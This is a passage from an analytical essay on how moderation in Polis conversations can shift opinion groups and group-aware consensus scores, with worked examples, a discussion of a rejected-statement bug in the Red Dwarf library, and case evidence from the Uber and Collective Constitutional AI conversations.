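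K-means requires the number of groups in advance, so Polis tries every number from two to five. It compares the results by silhouette coefficient, which is high when people are close to others in their own group and far from those in the nearest other group. The best number can change repeatedly, especially early in a conversation, so Polis adopts a new number only after it has scored best four times in a row.

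### Votes already cast on a rejected statement

Under permissive moderation, a statement may collect votes before a moderator rejects it. Polis Community's *API Reference* describes how Red Dwarf, an independent software library that reproduces Polis's calculations, handles these votes. Before running PCA, the library writes 0 in every row of the rejected statement's column, including the rows of people who never saw the statement. The column then has no variation, so the statement stops affecting the map.

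Small and colleagues disclosed a bug that results from writing zeros for rejected statements. The correction for people who cast few votes counted every rejected statement as one that the participant had voted on. They noted that heavy moderation would therefore bring the correction close to 1 for everyone.

The numbers from Collective Constitutional AI show how large the effect could be. Without the bug, Polis would multiply the distance from the centre by 3.0 for someone who voted on 30 of the 275 accepted statements, and by 1.7 for someone who voted on 100. If the software also counted 852 rejected statements as voted on, the factors would fall to 1.13 and 1.09. People with few votes would stay near the centre, where a small change in the map can move them into another group.

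Small and colleagues planned to fix the bug, but Red Dwarf still writes zeros, and a note in its code suggests trying missing values instead. The bug may therefore have lasted for years. Huang and colleagues published the notebook they used for Collective Constitutional AI, so readers should be able to check whether the bug affected their opinion groups.

Rejecting statements may also affect who meets the minimum number of votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls this minimum a "magic number" that is often seven and sometimes stricter. The project adds in another guide that people also qualify if they have voted on every statement available at the time, even if there were fewer than seven.

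Suppose someone casts nine votes and a moderator later rejects three of the statements. If Polis counted only votes on accepted statements, this person would have six, too few to stay in the opinion groups. The published descriptions aren't explicit about which votes count. The filter that Red Dwarf's documentation attributes to Polis only changes votes on rejected statements to zeros, which suggests that the person keeps all nine and stays in. An older function in the same library removes rejected statements before counting and would drop the person, but the documentation doesn't attribute that order to Polis.

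People below the minimum have no influence on the groups or on group-aware consensus, and there can be many of them. *Sorting a Public* counts 1,737 participants in the Uber conversation, while Small and colleagues analysed 1,238, so about 500 people seem to have been outside the groups. Most had probably left after a few votes, and there is no sign that rejections put them below the minimum.

Under strict moderation, a statement that a moderator rejects straight away usually has only its author's automatic "agree", so the rejection erases almost no voting data. It affects the opinion groups by preventing the votes that people would have cast on the statement.

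### How one duplicate can decide the groups

For example, suppose eight people vote on whether a chatbot should discuss politics (statement X) and whether it should make jokes (statement Y). Every combination of views is equally common. A third statement rewords X, and each person votes the same way on both versions.

| People | X: politics | Copy of X | Y: jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | Agree | Agree | Agree |
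| Cem, Dina | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Eva, Femi | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Gus, Hana | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |

Suppose Polis has to form two groups. If it splits people by their view on politics, everyone in a group has voted the same way on X and its copy, so those columns add nothing to the within-group sum of squares. On jokes, each group has two people at 1 and two at −1, so its average is 0 and each of the eight people is 1 away from their group's average. The total is therefore 8.

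If Polis splits them by their view on jokes instead, Y adds nothing, but X and its copy add 8 each, for a total of 16. Splitting by politics gives the smaller total, so the groups are for and against political discussion. (The map has two dimensions and the table has three columns, but nothing is lost, because X and its copy always move together.)

If a moderator rejects the copy of X, both splits have a total of 8, and the votes give no reason to prefer either one. If people had submitted a copy of Y instead and the moderator had accepted it, one group would be for jokes and the other against.

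| Accepted statements | Total if split by politics | Total if split by jokes | Better split |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, copy of X, Y | 8 | 16 | Politics |
| X, Y | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| X, Y, copy of Y | 16 | 8 | Jokes |

Everyone's opinions are the same in all three rows. More generally, with *a* versions of X and *b* versions of Y, the totals are 8*b* for the split by politics and 8*a* for the split by jokes. The groups therefore divide by whichever subject has more accepted statements.

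Moderators have reason to remove duplicates, because otherwise people could determine which issue divides the opinion groups by submitting the same point many times. But uneven enforcement can also affect what divides the groups. If a moderator rejects near-copies about politics but accepts near-copies about jokes, the groups are more likely to divide over jokes, even if each decision looks reasonable on its own.

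Duplicates of divisive statements affect the opinion groups most. If a share *p* of voters agree with a statement and the rest disagree, the variance of its column is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when opinion is evenly split and 0.19 when 95% agree. Collective Constitutional AI's two near-identical statements about bias therefore probably had little effect on the groups, if they were as popular as their selection for the constitution suggests.

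The example is artificial in several ways. Polis would not normally choose two groups here, because four groups of identical voters would have a perfect silhouette coefficient of 1, compared with about 0.58 for the split by politics. K-means can also miss the best split. If it started with Ana and Cem as the two centres, it would split people by jokes and stop there, even with the copy of X in the pool. In a real conversation, most of the table consists of averages, and one statement among hundreds has little influence unless two ways of splitting people are almost equally good.

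### How the groups determine a consensus score

The formula for group-aware consensus multiplies one estimate from each group:

consensus = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₖ,

where *k* is the number of groups and each *P* is the estimated share of a group that agrees with the statement:

*P* = (1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group).

The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments* describes the added 1 and 2 as pseudocounts. They are the same two imaginary votes that Polis adds for routing. Once a group has cast many votes, *P* is almost exactly the share of voters who agree.

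In another example, a large conversation has the same four combinations of views on politics and jokes, again equally common. A third statement is that the chatbot should be playful with children. Everyone who likes jokes supports it, and so do 71% of those who don't. Support for it doesn't depend on people's views on politics.

If the groups split by politics, half the members of each group like jokes, so support for the statement about children is (100% + 71%)/2, or 85.5%, in each group. The score is 0.855², or 0.731. If the groups split by jokes, support is 100% in one and 71% in the other, and the score is 1 × 0.71, or 0.71. The effective cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI was 0.723, so the statement would pass if the groups split by politics and fail if they split by jokes. The moderator could have determined the result by accepting or rejecting a copy of a statement about politics.

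If two groups of equal size have average support *m* and each group differs from that average by *d*, the score is (*m* + *d*)(*m* − *d*) = *m*² − *d*². In the example, *m* is 0.855 under both splits. Splitting by politics makes *d* zero, while splitting by jokes makes it 0.145, which lowers the score by 0.021. A statement's score falls most when the groups divide along the same line as opinion on that statement.

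The pseudocounts also matter when there are fewer votes. In Collective Constitutional AI, an average statement had about 70 votes per group, assuming groups of equal size. With that many votes, the statement about children would score 0.714 under one split and 0.694 under the other, and fail under both. It would need about 150 votes in each group to pass under the higher-scoring split.

The number of groups can also change a score. The table shows the score of a statement that 90% of every group supports, and the support it would need in every group to score 0.723. The table leaves out the pseudocounts.

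| Number of groups | Score with 90% support in each | Support needed in each for 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.810 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.656 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 0.590 | 93.7% |

A statement that nine in ten people support would pass the cut-off with three groups but fail with four. *Sorting a Public* suggests that Polis could always look for three or more groups, to avoid forcing people into two camps. That might describe opinion better, but anyone using a fixed cut-off would have to lower it.

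Huang and colleagues selected statements in order of consensus score until their list reached 95 ideas, rather than using a fixed cut-off. They reached that total at a score of 0.723. If Polis had found a third group and this had lowered every score equally, they would have selected the same statements and stopped at a lower score. A change in the groups affects this kind of selection only if it changes the order of the statements.

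The way participants split into groups can change how statements rank. A statement with 85% support in every group scores about 0.72 however participants divide into two groups. The statement about children ranks above it if the groups split by politics and below it if they split by jokes.

Changing the number of groups can reorder statements much more drastically when a minority gains or loses its own group. Suppose there are two groups of 500 people. Everyone in the first group supports a statement, while 400 people in the second support it and 100 oppose it. The statement's score is about 0.80. If those 100 people vote alike on enough other statements to form a third group, the score falls to about 0.01 because the new group opposes the statement. Another statement with 88% support in every group would fall only from 0.77 to 0.68, so it would move ahead of the first.

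Whether the 100 people form a group depends partly on the moderator. They need accepted statements on which they vote together and differently from everyone else. If the moderator rejects those statements as irrelevant or repetitive, Polis may merge the minority into a larger group, where its opposition affects consensus scores far less. But a faction would also be more likely to become a separate group if it submitted many versions of its main grievance. A moderator who removes only real duplicates takes away that advantage while leaving one version of each grievance to vote on.

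### Effects that do not depend on the groups

Rejections can change scores even if the groups stay the same, because each remaining statement receives more votes and the pseudocounts matter less. In Collective Constitutional AI, a statement with 88% support in each of two equal groups would score about 0.76 with 275 statements in the pool, but only 0.71 with all 1,127. This raises the scores of popular statements in general, so it changes their scores more than their order. The effect is larger when some statements have many more votes than others.

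Polis has a second measure of consensus, which ignores the groups. Red Dwarf's version pools all the votes, including those of people who cast too few to be in a group. It keeps statements that a majority agrees with, if the majority is too large to be likely by chance. It ranks them by a combination of the size of the majority and the strength of the evidence, then lists up to five. It makes a second list in the same way for statements that most people disagree with. Polis Community leaves rejected statements out of both lists, so a rejection can move the sixth statement up to fifth place. Otherwise, a rejection changes the lists only if it changes how people vote or how many votes the other statements get.

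An organiser could therefore compare a statement's overall majority with its group-aware score. If the majority is high but the score is middling, the result may depend on how Polis divided participants into groups. The vote shares within each group would show whether one group objects or support is spread over more groups.

Rejections also affect how people describe the groups. For each group, Polis lists the statements that best set it apart, using the ratio

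*R* = estimated share of the group that votes a certain way / estimated share of everyone else who does.

If 80% of a group agrees with a statement and 20% of everyone else does, *R* is 4. Polis multiplies this ratio by a measure of statistical confidence so that a handful of votes can't put a statement at the top of the group's list. Readers then use the lists to name the groups, as Small and colleagues did with the camps for and against Uber. If a moderator rejects the statement that best describes a group, another takes its place, and readers may give the same people a different label.

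### The Uber groups in July 2015

*Sorting a Public* provides the best evidence from a real conversation. A Polis data scientist recalculated the opinion groups for 30 daily snapshots of the Uber conversation, and the researchers compared the groups with the statements that appeared and disappeared. There were four groups on 15 July, the first official day of voting, three on 16 July and two on 17 July. There were still two when the exercise ended in mid-August.

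The moderator rejected and reworded statements throughout those three days. The researchers do not claim that moderation reduced a varied debate to two camps. They say their method cannot show anything definitive about the separate effects of users, moderators and the algorithm.

There are some reasons to doubt that erasing votes caused the change. Some of the longest statements that the moderator removed on 16 July had received very few votes, so setting their columns to zero would hardly have moved anyone on the map. The study also doesn't report whether the recalculation used each day's moderation decisions or the final ones. If it used the final ones, statements that the moderator later rejected were already missing from the first snapshot, so their removal cannot explain the difference between the snapshots.

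The moderator's new statements are a more plausible influence. The list contains 22 statements submitted by the end of 15 July and 14 dated 16 July, several of which the moderator wrote. Some repeated the demand to suspend Uber or act against it. Statements that divide people in the same way strengthen a single dividing line, as the copy of X did in the example.

But the number of groups could have fallen without any moderation. Small and colleagues warn that the best number can switch early in a conversation, when each vote changes the map more. Participants on the first day had only a small set of statements to vote on, and more people and votes arrived on the following days, so the four groups may have resulted from having too little data. The study doesn't report how much better four groups fitted on the first day than two or three, or whether the recalculation included the rule that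 a new number must fit best four times in a row.

The researchers observe that the split into two groups seems to have come slightly before the statements turned into arguments for and against Uber. The wave of praise for the company's service started on 17 July and grew over the following week. Participants could have seen the two groups on the screen and begun writing for one side or the other. Equally, their votes may have revealed an existing division that people only later put into words.

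By the end of the conversation, the main division was fairly strong. According to Small and colleagues, the first axis of the map accounted for 22% of the variation in votes and the second for 6.2%. If every statement behind the first axis contributed equally, a moderator would have had to remove about seven in ten of them to make the two axes equal. One more rejection is therefore unlikely to have replaced the division over Uber with a different one. But this calculation uses only the 98 statements left after moderation, and the axes might have been closer to equal with all 196.

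The boundary between the groups was less reliable than the main axis. On the map, participants formed one broad spectrum with two poles, not two separate clusters. K-means has to divide such a spectrum somewhere, and people near the dividing line can change groups after a small change in the votes. *Sorting a Public* also finds that many people on each side agreed with statements popular on the other. Its diagrams, as the paper notes, show only positive votes, so they may make the two sides look closer than they were.

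### Testing the effect on published data

No published study seems to have removed statements from real Polis data, or restored rejected ones, and measured how much the opinion groups and consensus scores changed. Bhatia and Sukthankar reused moderators' decisions from several conversations, but only to test whether a language model would make the same decisions. Gelauff compared how people voted on rejected and accepted statements but did not test how the rejections affected the groups.

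Such a study would not need special access. Red Dwarf can load a Polis export and repeat the calculation, and Polis Community's *Changelog* describes tests that compare Red Dwarf's results with real Polis output. A researcher could first check that the library reproduces the published groups, then leave out one accepted statement at a time and count how many participants change groups and how many statements cross the cut-off. The library also offers other grouping methods, so the researcher could test whether the groups depend more on the choice of statements or on k-means.

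Small changes in the data can visibly affect the results. An early version of Red Dwarf failed to download the last participant's votes, which made most of its PCA results slightly inaccurate, according to the changelog. The changelog has no information about whether anyone changed groups.

Leaving out accepted statements would show how fragile the results are, but it would not reverse the moderators' actual decisions. To reverse them, the researcher would have to put rejected statements back, and how hard this is depends on how many votes those statements have.

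The effect of a rejection is easiest to measure when the statement had already received several hundred votes, because the researcher can restore its column and run the calculation again. If only ten of a thousand participants had voted on it, averages would fill 99% of the column. The restored statement would then barely affect the map, even if it would have divided people sharply after a normal number of votes. Finding no change would therefore be weak evidence that the rejection had no effect.

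If moderators rejected the statement before anyone else could vote on it, as is usually the case for rejected statements under strict moderation, there is no column of votes to restore. The export preserves the text, but the text doesn't show who would have agreed. The statement might have had nearly everyone's support, or it might have divided people along the existing line or a new one, and each possibility would affect the groups differently.

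The researcher can reasonably guess how people would have voted on close duplicates. If a moderator rejected five statements that repeat an accepted one, the researcher could add five copies of the accepted statement's column, assuming people would have voted the same way each time. Recalculating the groups would then show how much they depended on removing repetition. In Collective Constitutional AI, where many of the 852 rejected statements were duplicates, this method could cover a large part of the moderation. Someone would first have to match each duplicate to an accepted statement, and the copied columns would make opinion look more settled than it was, because people don't always vote the same way on similar statements.

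The same method does not work for a statement that expresses a new idea. A researcher could invent votes for it and see which patterns would change the results, but the answer would depend on the invented votes. One such statement among 275 would probably change the groups little. Several hundred might change them a great deal, but nobody can tell from the existing votes whether they would.

Recalculation also leaves all other votes and statements unchanged. If a rejected statement had stayed in the conversation, some participants would have voted on it and cast fewer votes on others. The new votes would have changed the opinion map, which Polis's routing uses to choose which statements to show next. Some participants would also have written different statements after reading the rejected one.

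Only an experiment could include these effects. An organiser could randomly assign participants to separate conversations with the same prompt and seed statements, and have moderators apply a strict rule in some and a lenient one in others. Each rule would need several conversations, because even two conversations under the same rule would produce somewhat different statements and groups.
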